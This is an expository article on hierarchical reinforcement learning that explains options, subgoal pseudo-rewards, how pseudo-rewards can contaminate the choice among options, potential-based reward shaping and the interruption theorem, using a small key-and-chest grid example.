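# Interrupting Options, and Subgoal Rewards That Outlast Their Use

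## Options, subgoals and pseudo-rewards

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that learns by acting, divides a long task into shorter pieces. The agent learns a separate behaviour for each piece and chooses among these behaviours as it goes. A piece often has a subgoal, such as reaching a doorway or picking up a key, and the training algorithm rewards the agent for achieving it even though the task itself gives no reward for it. This works well while the subgoal helps with the task. But when the task changes, a subgoal that used to help may only slow the agent down, and some agents keep pursuing it while others drop it.

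Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, or worth as a means to something else, from final value, or worth for its own sake. An agent that keeps pursuing a useless subgoal may seem to have begun valuing a means for its own sake. Whether it has depends on why it keeps pursuing the subgoal.

### Reward and value

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number that the agent receives after each action. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, so a state has to include everything that bears on the future. The agent acts by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect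 from there on:

$$V(s) = E\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many tasks run in episodes that end in a terminal state, and if every episode does end, $\gamma$ can be 1 and the value is a plain sum of rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses such a task, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid loses 1 for every action and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. The reward that defines what the agent should achieve overall is called the task reward, to distinguish it from the artificial reward introduced below.

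### The key and the chest

Most of the arithmetic needs only a small example in the same style. An agent moves on a grid, one cell north, south, east or west at a time. Each step gives a reward of -1, and there is no discounting. A key lies 4 steps west of the start, a chest 4 steps east, and an exit 2 steps north. Opening the chest requires the key and gives a reward of 20. Leaving by the exit gives a reward of 5. Either one ends the episode.

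Fetching the key and carrying it to the chest takes 4 steps west and 8 steps back east, so the plan is worth 20 − 12 = 8. Leaving at once is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The agent should fetch the key, although the key itself gives no reward.

Suppose the chest's reward drops to 0 and everything else stays the same, so the exit is still worth 3. An agent that fetches the key and then leaves needs 4 steps to reach the key and 6 more to reach the exit, and ends with 5 − 10 = −5.

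| Plan from the start | Steps | Value while the chest pays 20 | Value once it pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then chest | 12 | 8 | −12 |
| Exit | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Key, then exit | 10 | −5 | −5 |

Once the chest is worthless, both plans that include the key are worse than simply leaving. The better one is worth −5, which is 8 less than leaving.

### Options and the choice among them

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the field its standard way of describing a behaviour that lasts for several steps. They call it an option and define it by three components, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

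- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- $\pi$ is the option's own policy, which picks the actions while the option runs.
- $\beta(s)$, the termination condition, is the probability that the option ends on arriving in state $s$.

Opening a door is an everyday example of an option. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. An ordinary single action is also an option, one that always ends after one step. In the simplest case $\beta$ depends only on the current state, so an option with a time limit needs a slightly wider definition that lets it count its own steps.

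The grid needs three options. The key option can start in any cell while the agent lacks the key. It moves the agent straight to the key and has $\beta = 1$ on the key's cell and $\beta = 0$ everywhere else. The chest option can start only when the agent holds the key. The exit option can start anywhere.

The policy over options, often written $\mu$, chooses which option to run. In call-and-return execution, the most common arrangement, $\mu$ picks an option, the agent follows that option's policy until its termination condition ends it, and $\mu$ picks again only after that. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) gives this as the basic execution model, with the cycle repeating until the episode ends. The name comes from computer programming, where a main program calls a subroutine and waits for it to return.

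Call-and-return execution can save computation. Choosing an option may take a lot of it, for instance to search through possible futures, while following one takes little. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, that call-and-return spreads the computation for one choice over the whole life of the option. The drawback, they add, is that the agent is committed to the option until it ends, even when what it has seen since starting makes the option a poor one.

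To choose well, $\mu$ needs to know what each option is worth to the task. The option value $Q(s,o)$ is the task reward that the agent can expect if it runs option $o$ from state $s$ and then goes on choosing by $\mu$. Without discounting, and with $k$ for the number of steps until the option ends,

$$Q(s,o) = E\left[\,r_1 + \cdots + r_k + V(s_k)\,\right]$$

where $V(s_k)$ is the value, under $\mu$, of the state in which the option ends. While the chest pays 20, an agent standing on the key's cell can go on to earn 20 − 8 = 12, so the key option is worth −4 + 12 = 8 at the start. Once the chest pays nothing, the best continuation from the key is the exit, at 5 − 6 = −1, and the option's value falls to −4 − 1 = −5. These are the figures in the table again, but in this form all of the key option's worth comes from the last term. The walk costs 4 in either case.

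An agent that lacks a model of its surroundings has to learn these values by trial. In the basic method that Sutton and colleagues describe, the agent keeps a stored estimate of $Q(s,o)$ for each state and option, and corrects it only when an option ends:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward collected while the option ran, $s'$ is the state where it ended, and $\alpha$ is a step size that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. (The original has a discount factor in front of the maximum.) The correction relies on the stored estimates for the options available in $s'$, so if those are wrong, the corrected estimate will be wrong too.

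### Subgoals and their values

So far the key option's policy has been given, but usually an algorithm has to train it, and training needs a target. That target is a subgoal, a state or set of states that the option should reach. Klissarov and colleagues describe one family of methods that looks for bottlenecks, which are states the agent must pass through to reach a larger region. One of their examples is a video-game key that unlocks further levels. Once the algorithm has found such a state, it attaches a reward to it and trains an option's policy to collect that reward.

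The reward goes by several names. Sutton and colleagues assign a "terminal subgoal value" $g(s)$ to each state in which the option may end. Dietterich defines a "pseudo-reward" for each transition into a state that ends the subtask. Klissarov and colleagues prefer "option reward", which in their definition may also be paid along the way. Pseudo-reward is the most useful of these names here, because it is a reminder that the number is no part of the task reward. It also leaves "subgoal value" free for the value function inside the option, the one that training tries to raise:

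$$V_g(s) = E\left[\,r_1 + \cdots + r_k + g(s_k)\,\right]$$

The subgoal value has the same form as the option value except in its last term. It replaces $V(s_k)$, the expected return from the rest of the task after the option ends, with $g(s_k)$, a number that someone chose.

Suppose the pseudo-reward for ending on the key's cell is 10. The subgoal value of the start is then −4 + 10 = 6. Changing the chest's reward from 20 to 0 lowers the option value from 8 to −5 but leaves the subgoal value at 6. Any positive pseudo-reward would have trained the same walk, since this option can end only on the key's cell and the shortest route there is best whatever the pseudo-reward. Dietterich gives goal states a pseudo-reward of 0 and all other end states a fixed penalty, such as −100.

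It would be a mistake to see a fault in the constant 6. An option is a skill, and the point of having it is to keep it for occasions when it is useful. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this an explicit part of their method. Their options collect the task reward on the way, and on stopping they receive the estimated value of the state plus a bonus,

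$$(\bar{w}_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

where $x_i$ is some feature of the state (holding the key, say), $w_i$ is what that feature currently adds to the estimated value, and $\bar{w}_i$ is one of the highest figures that $w_i$ has reached. When the bonus and the estimated value are added together, $w_i$ cancels. A fall in the feature's present worth therefore leaves the incentive to attain it untouched, and the authors intend this, so that the agent has the option ready when the feature becomes valuable again.

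The same paper warns about subtasks that leave out the task reward. In a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, each step in part of the first room carries a penalty of 1. An option trained only to reach the doorway by the shortest path goes straight through the penalized region, while one also trained on the task reward goes around it. Planning was much faster with the second option. By the paper's measure, planning with the first option was slower than planning with single steps alone.

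In their 1999 paper, Sutton and colleagues use "intra-option learning" for a faster way to learn the task values of options, $Q(s,o)$. The agent learns from every step instead of waiting for an option to end, and it updates every option that would have taken the same action, including options it is not running. Despite the similar name, this method does not train the "intra-option policy", which is the term the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for $\pi$, the policy inside an option. It does not estimate subgoal values either.

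### Why an agent might still fetch the key

Persistence is the continued pursuit of a subgoal after it has stopped serving the task. In the example, the agent walks west even though the chest is worthless. How to interpret this depends first on what the agent could have known. If it has not been told that the chest is now empty and cannot observe the change from where it stands, fetching the key is sensible given its evidence. Its behaviour then reflects ignorance and is no evidence that it values the key any differently from before. An experiment that changes the reward without giving the agent a way to detect the change therefore cannot reveal persistence of value.

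Even with this information, an agent may keep going because it can't break off its current option. Suppose it learns that the chest is empty just after selecting the key option. Its option values may be correct from that moment, −5 for the key and 3 for the exit, but under call-and-return it makes no new choice until it reaches the key. It walks the 4 steps, turns round and leaves, 8 points worse off than if it had left at once. In the next episode it goes straight to the exit. The remedy is interruption, ending an option early when switching has a higher option value than continuing. Sutton and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this never does worse than letting options finish.

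Another possible cause is a stale value, a stored estimate that was right for the old task reward and that nothing has yet corrected. The update rule above shows how this comes about. Take the fastest possible learner, with $\alpha = 1$, which always picks the option with the highest stored value and has to find out about the chest by opening it:

1. In the first episode after the change it fetches the key, which is plain ignorance. On reaching the key it still has 12 stored for the chest option, so the start's estimate for the key option stays at −4 + 12 = 8. Then it opens the chest, gets nothing, and lowers the chest option's value at the key from 12 to −8.
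2. In the second episode it has met the evidence, but the estimate it consults at the start is still 8, against 3 for the exit. It fetches the key again. Only on arrival does it correct the 8 to −5.
3. In the third episode it leaves at once.

The agent persists in making the second trip because its value estimate is stale. A smaller step size would lead to more such trips. Allowing the agent to interrupt would not have prevented this one, because it would compare 8 with 3 and find no reason to switch.

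The remaining cause is a pseudo-reward that is counted when the agent chooses among options. Dietterich says that pseudo-rewards then "contaminate" the values the agent uses to choose. If the 10 points for reaching the key are included, the key option scores −5 + 10 = 5, which beats the exit's 3. The agent then fetches the key even if it has learned that the chest is empty and can turn back at any step. It does so again in the next episode, because further experience of the empty chest doesn't remove the 10 points.

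## Theory: what a pseudo-reward adds, and where it can leak

An agent can use a pseudo-reward to train an option, but problems arise when the pseudo-reward also enters the choice among options. Theorists have worked out how to keep the two calculations separate. Their results also show what an option can still respond to when the task changes and what it will miss.

### Options that can end only at their subgoal

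In the 1999 paper, Sutton and colleagues assign terminal subgoal values $g(s)$ to the states in a set $G$. They consider only options that end "only and always" in $G$, so $\beta(s) = 1$ inside the set and $\beta(s) = 0$ elsewhere. The best of these options is the one with the highest subgoal value.

An agent can learn such an option by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. If $s'$ lies outside $G$, the update is

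$$Q_g(s,a) \leftarrow Q_g(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a') - Q_g(s,a)\,\right]$$

and if $s'$ lies inside $G$, it is

$$Q_g(s,a) \leftarrow Q_g(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, g(s') - Q_g(s,a)\,\right]$$

The update uses the estimated value of the next state $s'$ unless $s'$ is in $G$, in which case it uses $g(s')$, so nothing that happens after the option ends can affect the result. Sutton and colleagues tried this on a grid of rooms, with eight options that each led out of a room by a particular hallway. The target hallway had a subgoal value of 1, and every other state outside the room had 0. The agent could learn all eight skills without a task. There was no goal, all task rewards were 0 and the agent moved at random, yet the estimates reliably approached their correct values.

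For the key option, $G$ contains a single cell, so every qualifying option collects the same $g$ and, without discounting, only the penalties along the route determine which is best. The chest's reward isn't part of this comparison, so its fall from 20 to 0 has no effect on training. Lowering $g$ would not help either. With $g = -1000$, the best qualifying option is still the 4-step walk, at −1004, because every alternative takes a longer walk to the same cell.

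Discounting leaves a small loophole, unrelated to the chest, because an option that never ends also satisfies the definition. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of −1 per step, wandering forever gives a discounted return of −10, so a $g$ below −10 would make wandering better than arriving. The example assumes that the key option cannot use the exit, because the end of an episode also ends whatever option is running.

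Task rewards along the route still count. If a penalty appears on the direct path, the option will learn to go around it with more training. But the option will still end at the key, so $\mu$, the policy over options, determines whether the agent fetches the key at all.

### What the parent task knows

Dietterich's method, MAXQ, makes this division of labour explicit. A programmer divides the task into subtasks, each of which may call other subtasks, down to single actions. For each subtask the programmer specifies the states that end it, the actions and subtasks it may call, and the pseudo-rewards for its end states. The value of choosing $a$ in state $s$ while carrying out subtask $i$ then splits in two:

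$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the task reward the agent expects while $a$ runs. The completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the task reward it expects from the end of $a$ until the end of $i$.

Dietterich works this out for a taxi one square from its passenger. The whole task calls a subtask for getting the passenger, which calls a subtask for navigating, which calls the single action north. That action gives −1 and finishes the navigation subtask, so completing that subtask adds 0. Picking up the passenger gives another −1 and finishes the subtask of getting the passenger. Delivery takes 8 more actions and earns 20, which adds 12, so the state is worth −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

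In the key example, the whole task has $V = -4$ for the walk to the key and $C = 12$ for what follows. When the chest becomes worthless, $C$ falls to −1 and $V$ stays at −4. The change therefore affects only the parent's completion function, and the key subtask has nothing to relearn. Other tasks can also keep using the key subtask, much as the taxi uses one navigation subtask to fetch and deliver the passenger.

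This independence can make the overall policy worse. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the most task reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. MAXQ aims for recursive optimality, a weaker condition in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, pseudo-reward included, given the policies of the subtasks below it. In his example of a policy that is recursively but not hierarchically optimal, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of −1 per move. The state just beyond the upper door has a value of −2, and the one beyond the lower door −6. The subtask for leaving the room ends at either door, with a pseudo-reward of 0 for both, so the robot learns to take the nearer door. If it starts 4 steps from the upper door and 2 from the lower one, it leaves by the lower door and takes 8 moves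 to reach the goal, when the upper door would have taken 6.

Setting the two pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 fixes this, because the doors then have the same relative value in the subtask as in the whole task. Dean and Lin proposed in 1995 to find such numbers automatically by guessing them, solving the hierarchy and revising the guesses. Dietterich objects that repeatedly solving the hierarchy may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy. In practice he leaves the choice to the programmer, who can also supply several copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let the agent learn which works best.

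Pseudo-rewards that fit one task can be worse than zeros in the next. Suppose the goal moves, so that the upper door is now worth −6 and the lower one −2. If the robot starts in the same spot and still follows the tuned pseudo-rewards, it leaves by the upper door and needs 10 moves. With zeros, it would take the lower door and need 4. Even with perfectly accurate values, the parent task may be unable to prevent this, because it can call the subtask but can't control which door the robot takes. This is persistence inside an option, caused by a pseudo-reward that was a sound estimate for the old task.

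Dietterich also describes a mistake that traps the robot in a loop. In this example, the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room counts as achieved when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, much like the definition for the first room. From all except a few states near the goal, the shortest way to complete the subtask is to go back through a door. The robot leaves the first room by entering the second, then leaves the second by entering the first, and repeats this forever, receiving a reward of −1 for each move. Accurate task values at the top again don't help, because every policy that the hierarchy allows from those states contains the loop. Counting only the goal as success fixes the problem. Dietterich warns that such errors are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in larger problems.

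### Two sets of books

Dietterich's basic learning algorithm covers only hierarchies in which every pseudo-reward is zero. The obvious way to extend it, adding the pseudo-reward to the completion function of the subtask that receives it, causes contamination. The parent task's choices depend on the subtask's value, and the parent's value in turn affects the level above, so the pseudo-reward spreads up the hierarchy. In effect, the agent is now solving a decision problem with a different reward.

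The extended algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two completion functions for every subtask. One of them, $\tilde{C}$, includes the pseudo-reward $\tilde{R}$, and the agent uses it only to choose actions inside the subtask. The other, $C$, leaves the pseudo-reward out, and the parent task uses it to work out what calling the subtask is worth. After each action $a$ in subtask $i$, which leads from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm finds the action that looks best inside the subtask,

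$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\left[\,\tilde{C}(i,s',a') + V(a',s')\,\right]$$

and then makes two updates (without discounting):

$$\tilde{C}(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C}(i,s,a) + \alpha\left[\,\tilde{R}_i(s') + \tilde{C}(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\,\right]$$

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\left[\,C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\,\right]$$

If $s'$ ends the subtask, the first bracket contains only the pseudo-reward and the second contains 0. Both updates must use the same $a^*$, even where a different action would earn more task reward. The parent needs an estimate of the task reward the agent will actually earn inside the subtask, where the agent uses $\tilde{C}$ to choose actions.

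With a pseudo-reward of 10 for the key, the two functions differ by 10 at every step of the walk. One step from the key, moving west is worth −1 + 10 = 9 inside the subtask but counts as −1 in the parent. At the start of the walk, the values are 6 and −4, and the parent adds its own completion value only to the −4.

Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy with probability 1. The proof requires that the agent keeps trying every action, that its choices eventually become greedy with a fixed rule for ties, and that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. It also assumes that the task doesn't change. If the task changes only once, the argument applies to the new task from that point, so the parent's values will eventually become correct. This can take arbitrarily long, and a step size that has already shrunk makes it slower.

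### How big a leak has to be

Suppose the chest loses its value after the agent has taken 2 of the 4 steps to the key. The agent knows this and can change course. Continuing takes 2 steps to the key and 6 more to the exit, for a return of 5 − 8 = −3. Turning back takes 4 steps to the exit, for a return of 5 − 4 = 1. An agent whose values exclude the pseudo-reward $g$ turns back. If $g$ leaks into the comparison, continuing scores $-3 + g$, and the agent continues whenever $g$ exceeds 4.

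| Steps left to the key | Value of carrying on | Value of heading for the exit | Leak needed to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the start) | −5 | 3 | more than 8 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | more than 6 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | more than 4 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | more than 2 |

The threshold is twice the remaining distance because each further step west adds a step back. At the start of a new episode, the agent goes to the key only if the leak is more than 8.

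With a leak of 6, the agent therefore ignores the key in a new episode. But if it is already 2 steps from the key when it finds out about the chest, it finishes the trip first. The key is now near enough that the same 6 points outweigh what the agent loses by going on. The steps it has already taken don't enter the calculation, although an observer might conclude that the agent hates to waste them.

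More experience corrects a stale value but does not remove the leak. Once the later estimates are right, each update multiplies a stale value's remaining error by $1-\alpha$, so the estimate for the key option falls towards −5. A contaminated estimate settles at $-5 + g$ instead (5 with the pseudo-reward of 10), because the algorithm includes $g$ in the reward on every arrival. The agent's predictions then match its experience exactly, so further updates do not correct the estimate.

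If the 10 points stay inside the option, the option's policy still leads straight to the key, but the policy over options compares −5 with 3 and never calls it. Nobody has to lower the pseudo-reward or retrain anything, and the option can be used again if the chest fills up.

### Extra rewards that cancel

The agent can pick up the key only once per episode, which limits the damage. If it could drop the key, step away and come back for another 10 points, it would gain 8 points each time and never leave. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop that earned the reward repeatedly.

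Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that rules such loops out. Adding a reward to guide learning goes by the name of shaping, and theirs is potential-based shaping. It gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that runs through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, these rewards add up to

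$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials in between cancel, because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each transition subtracts what the one before it added. The agent cannot influence the potential of the state where it starts. That leaves the last state, and the extra reward is certain to leave the ranking of policies alone only if every terminal state has a potential of 0. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states the same result in terms of the best achievable values:

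$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The amount subtracted is the same for every action in a state, so the best action remains the best.

In the grid, suppose the potential is 10 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode has ended. Picking up the key adds 10 points, and leaving with it subtracts them. Fetching the key and then leaving is worth −5 + 10 − 10 = −5, so the agent goes straight to the exit. If the programmer mistakenly leaves the potential at 10 in the terminal state, the 10 points are never subtracted. The trip is then worth 5, and the leak returns in full because the agent goes for the key.

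Some designers accept that risk on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, but does not adopt it because it wants faster learning. In a task that gives reward only at the goal, the rule gives every failed episode the same total reward, however close the agent came. Keeping the potential at the end of the episode has a stronger effect on learning, but no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

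Where the condition holds, it holds for any potential and any task reward. When the chest loses its value, the designer doesn't have to revise the potential, and the best policy under the shaped reward is still the best policy for the new task. $\Phi$ still favors holding the key, but this is no worse than a wrong first guess, because a shaped learner is known to make the same updates as an unshaped one whose estimates start at $\Phi$. The outdated potential can send the agent west in parts of the grid it has hardly explored, but experience corrects this, whereas it never corrects a leaked pseudo-reward.

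Subgoals can serve as potentials too. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on the history of visited states, so that it can reflect which of an ordered series of subgoals the agent has reached, and shows that the best policy still does not change. A potential may also depend on the action, but then the amount subtracted differs between actions, and the agent has to add it back before choosing one.

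An ordinary pseudo-reward is harder to convert. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to turn any extra reward into a potential over states, actions and time, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They suggested fading out the extra reward during training instead. By the thresholds above, if a leak of 10 shrinks evenly to 0 over 100 episodes and the agent's estimates keep up, the agent fetches the useless key for about the first 20 episodes and then stops.

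A designer might also want to revise the potential once the task has changed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that vary with time. This works because each transition subtracts the potential the agent actually received, even if the designer has since changed it. If the designer cuts the key's potential from 10 to 0 while the agent is carrying the key, the next transition still subtracts 10. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt the extra reward during training, and finds that how fast that reward can change without destabilizing learning is still an open problem.

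Shaping avoids contamination, but it can't replace a pseudo-reward. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, so an agent that trains on the shaped reward learns only to do the task, without learning a separate skill for fetching keys that it can use later. To learn that skill, the agent needs a reward for reaching the key, and that reward must not cancel out.

### Options that keep the task reward

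In their 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, Sutton and colleagues give the option such a reward, the stopping bonus, on top of the task reward and the estimated value of the state where it stops. They explain that without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would add nothing.

These options can stop in any state, and they do so as soon as the stopping value $z(s)$ is at least as high as the subtask value of continuing. The agent can therefore skip the subgoal, which it cannot do with the options in the 1999 paper. In the two-room grid, where the doorway is the subgoal, an agent in the second room goes back for the bonus if it is near the doorway, but goes to the goal if it is nearer to the goal.

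How far this freedom goes depends on the size of the bonus. Sutton and colleagues varied the weight $\bar{w}$ that stands in for the doorway's own value. With a weight of 1, the option takes a longer path around the penalized cells in the first room. With 100, it takes the shortest path through them, like an option trained to ignore the task reward. With 10, its behavior is in between.

For the key, let the feature be standing on the key's cell with the key in hand. That state was worth 12 while the chest gave a reward, so let $\bar{w}$ be 12. After the change the state is worth −1, but its stopping value is still 12. From the start, fetching the key scores −4 + 12 = 8 inside the subtask, while stopping at once scores 3, the current value of the start, so the option still leads to the key. The bonus is now 12 − (−1) = 13, well over the 8 points lost by making the detour. If the walk to the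 key instead lost 20 points, fetching the key would score −20 + 12 = −8, and the option would stop at once. An option that can end only on the key's cell would still make the walk and lose the 20 points.

So these options respond to costs on the way but not to the loss of what made the subgoal worth reaching. What prevents contamination is the planning step. For each option the agent learns a model with two parts, the task reward $r(s,o)$ that it collects while the option runs and the probability $p(s' \mid s,o)$ of ending in each state, discounted by the time taken. It then plans by repeating the update

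$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{o}\left[\,r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')\,\right]$$

The bonus does not appear in it. After the chest loses its value, the key option contributes −4 − 1 = −5 and the exit contributes 3, so the planner does not choose the key option. Dietterich's two completion functions also keep the bonus separate.

Sutton and colleagues tested the design in a larger grid of four rooms, where a move goes in the intended direction only two times in three. Planning was faster with reward-respecting options than with options from three other methods. One of the three learns options from the task reward alone, with no separate stopping value, and it rarely produced four distinct and useful options, which supports the case for a bonus. The task reward stayed the same in all these experiments, so they do not test the argument for holding $\bar{w}$ at an old high value, which is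 that the feature may become valuable again.

The option models can also go out of date. Sutton and colleagues assume that these models will normally be accurate and stable while the values keep changing. That holds when the chest's contents change, since the walk still costs 4 and ends at the key, but it fails when the change affects the route. If the walk comes to cost 20, the planner will still count it as 4 until the agent relearns the model, and may send the agent for a key that is no longer worth the trip.

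## Theory: when breaking off an option is guaranteed to help

An agent that ignores pseudo-rewards when choosing among options will not start the key option once it knows that the chest is empty. But it may learn this halfway to the key, and under call-and-return execution it must then finish the walk even if all its values are correct. The interruption theorem (Sutton et al., 1999) shows when the agent can safely break off instead.

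### The interruption theorem

While option $o$ is running, the agent can compare two values in each state $s$ that it passes through. The value of continuing is $Q^\mu(s,o)$. The value of stopping and letting the policy over options choose afresh is

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_{o'} \mu(o' \mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,o')$$

This is an average over the options that $\mu$ might pick, weighted by the probability of each. The rule is to end $o$ in state $s$ if $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$. The resulting policy, $\mu'$, has the same preferences among options as $\mu$, and the only difference is that options can now end early. The theorem has two parts:

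- In every state $s$, $V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$.
- The inequality is strict in any state from which $\mu'$ has some chance of reaching an interruption.

Sutton, Singh and colleagues call the underlying observation "natural, even obvious" in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*. It still needs a proof, because $Q^\mu$ and $V^\mu$ are calculated for an agent that runs every later option to its end, which an interrupting agent does not always do.

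The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and then follows $\mu$ as before, letting every later option finish. Some runs of the first option never reach a state where the rule applies, and the rule makes no difference to them. Now take a run that does reach such a state, $x$, after $k$ steps and with a total reward of $r$. If the agent stops there, it can expect

$$r + \gamma^k V^\mu(x)$$

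Without the rule, the option would have ended in $x$ anyway with probability $\beta(x)$ and would otherwise have carried on, for an expected return of

$$r + \gamma^k\left[\,\beta(x)\,V^\mu(x) + (1-\beta(x))\,Q^\mu(x,o)\,\right]$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the gain from interrupting:

$$\gamma^k\,(1-\beta(x))\left[\,V^\mu(x) - Q^\mu(x,o)\,\right]$$

The last factor is positive because the agent stops only where $V^\mu$ exceeds $Q^\mu$, so the gain is positive unless the option was certain to end in $x$ anyway. This means one interruptible option followed by $\mu$ is at least as good as $\mu$ alone.

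The rest of the proof repeats this argument for each later option. When the first option ends in some state $y$, the agent's expected return from there is $V^\mu(y)$. Making the second option interruptible cannot lower this value, and the same holds for the third option and all later ones. In the limit every option is interruptible, so the agent is following $\mu'$, and its value is at least as high as under $\mu$.

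In the grid, the theorem guarantees that an agent with this freedom won't keep switching between options forever without finishing any. Every step gives a reward of $-1$, so with endless switching the total reward would fall without limit, but $\mu'$ has to do at least as well as $\mu$, which does finish.

Suppose the agent is 2 steps from the key when it learns that the chest is empty. Continuing is worth −3 and heading for the exit is worth 1, so it turns back and gains 4. Counting the 2 steps it has already taken, it ends the episode with −1 instead of −5.

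This assumes that $\mu$ would now choose the exit in that cell. If $\mu$ still picked the key option wherever the agent lacks the key, $V^\mu$ would also be −3, and the rule would never apply. Sutton and colleagues note that the same proof covers switching to an option that $\mu$ would not have picked, as long as that option is better than continuing. An agent that always picks the option with the highest value doesn't need this extension.

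### How often to check

The agent may interrupt an option wherever continuing is worth less than choosing again, but the theorem still holds if the agent skips some of these interruptions. An agent that knows the option values in only part of the grid can interrupt there, let its options run everywhere else, and keep the guarantee.

At the other extreme, the agent can check at every step and always switch to the option with the highest value, which Dietterich calls polling. It may then never follow any option for more than one step. Sutton and colleagues argue that options are useful even then, because the agent can calculate its values much faster by planning with long options than with single steps. Once it has those values, comparing them at each step takes little computation, which is why Sutton and colleagues call interruption a "nearly free improvement".

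Checking at every step takes more computation for an agent that has to search through possible futures each time it makes a choice. Klissarov and colleagues describe a compromise where the agent checks every $k$ steps. With $k = 1$, its behaviour depends only on the current state and option. With a larger $k$, it also depends on how many steps remain until the next check, so a full description of the agent's situation has to include that number.

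*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) applies the theorem to language-model agents that run machine-learning experiments in alternating sessions. Each session is an option, and a cap ends it after $k$ experiments without checking whether continuing would be better. The paper derives the cap's effect on performance from the advantage at each forced break, which is the value of starting the next session minus the value of continuing the current one. This advantage can be negative, and the guarantee applies only where it is zero or positive. The case for short caps therefore rests on measurements. Across eleven configurations, a cap of 5 kept about 98% of the observed gains with about 74% of the experiments.

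In the grid, a forced stop can hurt the agent. While the chest still gives a reward of 20, continuing the key option from 2 steps away is worth −2 + 12 = 10. If a timer stopped the agent there and sent it to the exit, which is worth 1, the agent would lose 9 points. If the timer only made the agent choose again, the agent would pick the key option again and lose nothing.

### Tasks that never end

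Some tasks have no episodes, and a designer may care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extend the theorem to this case. They write $r(\mu)$ for the long-run average reward per step under $\mu$, and define the value of an option by how far the rewards exceed that average:

$$q_\mu(s,o) = E\left[\,(r_1 - r(\mu)) + (r_2 - r(\mu)) + \cdots\,\right]$$

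Each step now counts against an option by the average reward that the agent could have earned in the same time. This can change which option is best. Suppose the grid restarted immediately after every ending. If the chest were still worth 20 points, fetching the key and opening the chest would earn 8 points in 12 steps, about 0.67 per step, while leaving by the exit would earn 3 points in 2 steps, or 1.5 per step. An agent that maximizes average reward should therefore ignore the key even when the chest is full.

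The interruption rule is the same as before, with $q_\mu$ in place of $Q^\mu$ and the matching average over options, $v_\mu$, in place of $V^\mu$. The new policy's average reward is at least as high as the old one's. The proof also starts with a single interruptible option and then extends the comparison to $K$ options in a row. If these options start in $s$ and end in $s_K$,

$$E[\text{total reward}] - r(\mu)\,E[\text{total steps}] \;\ge\; v_\mu(s) - E[v_\mu(s_K)]$$

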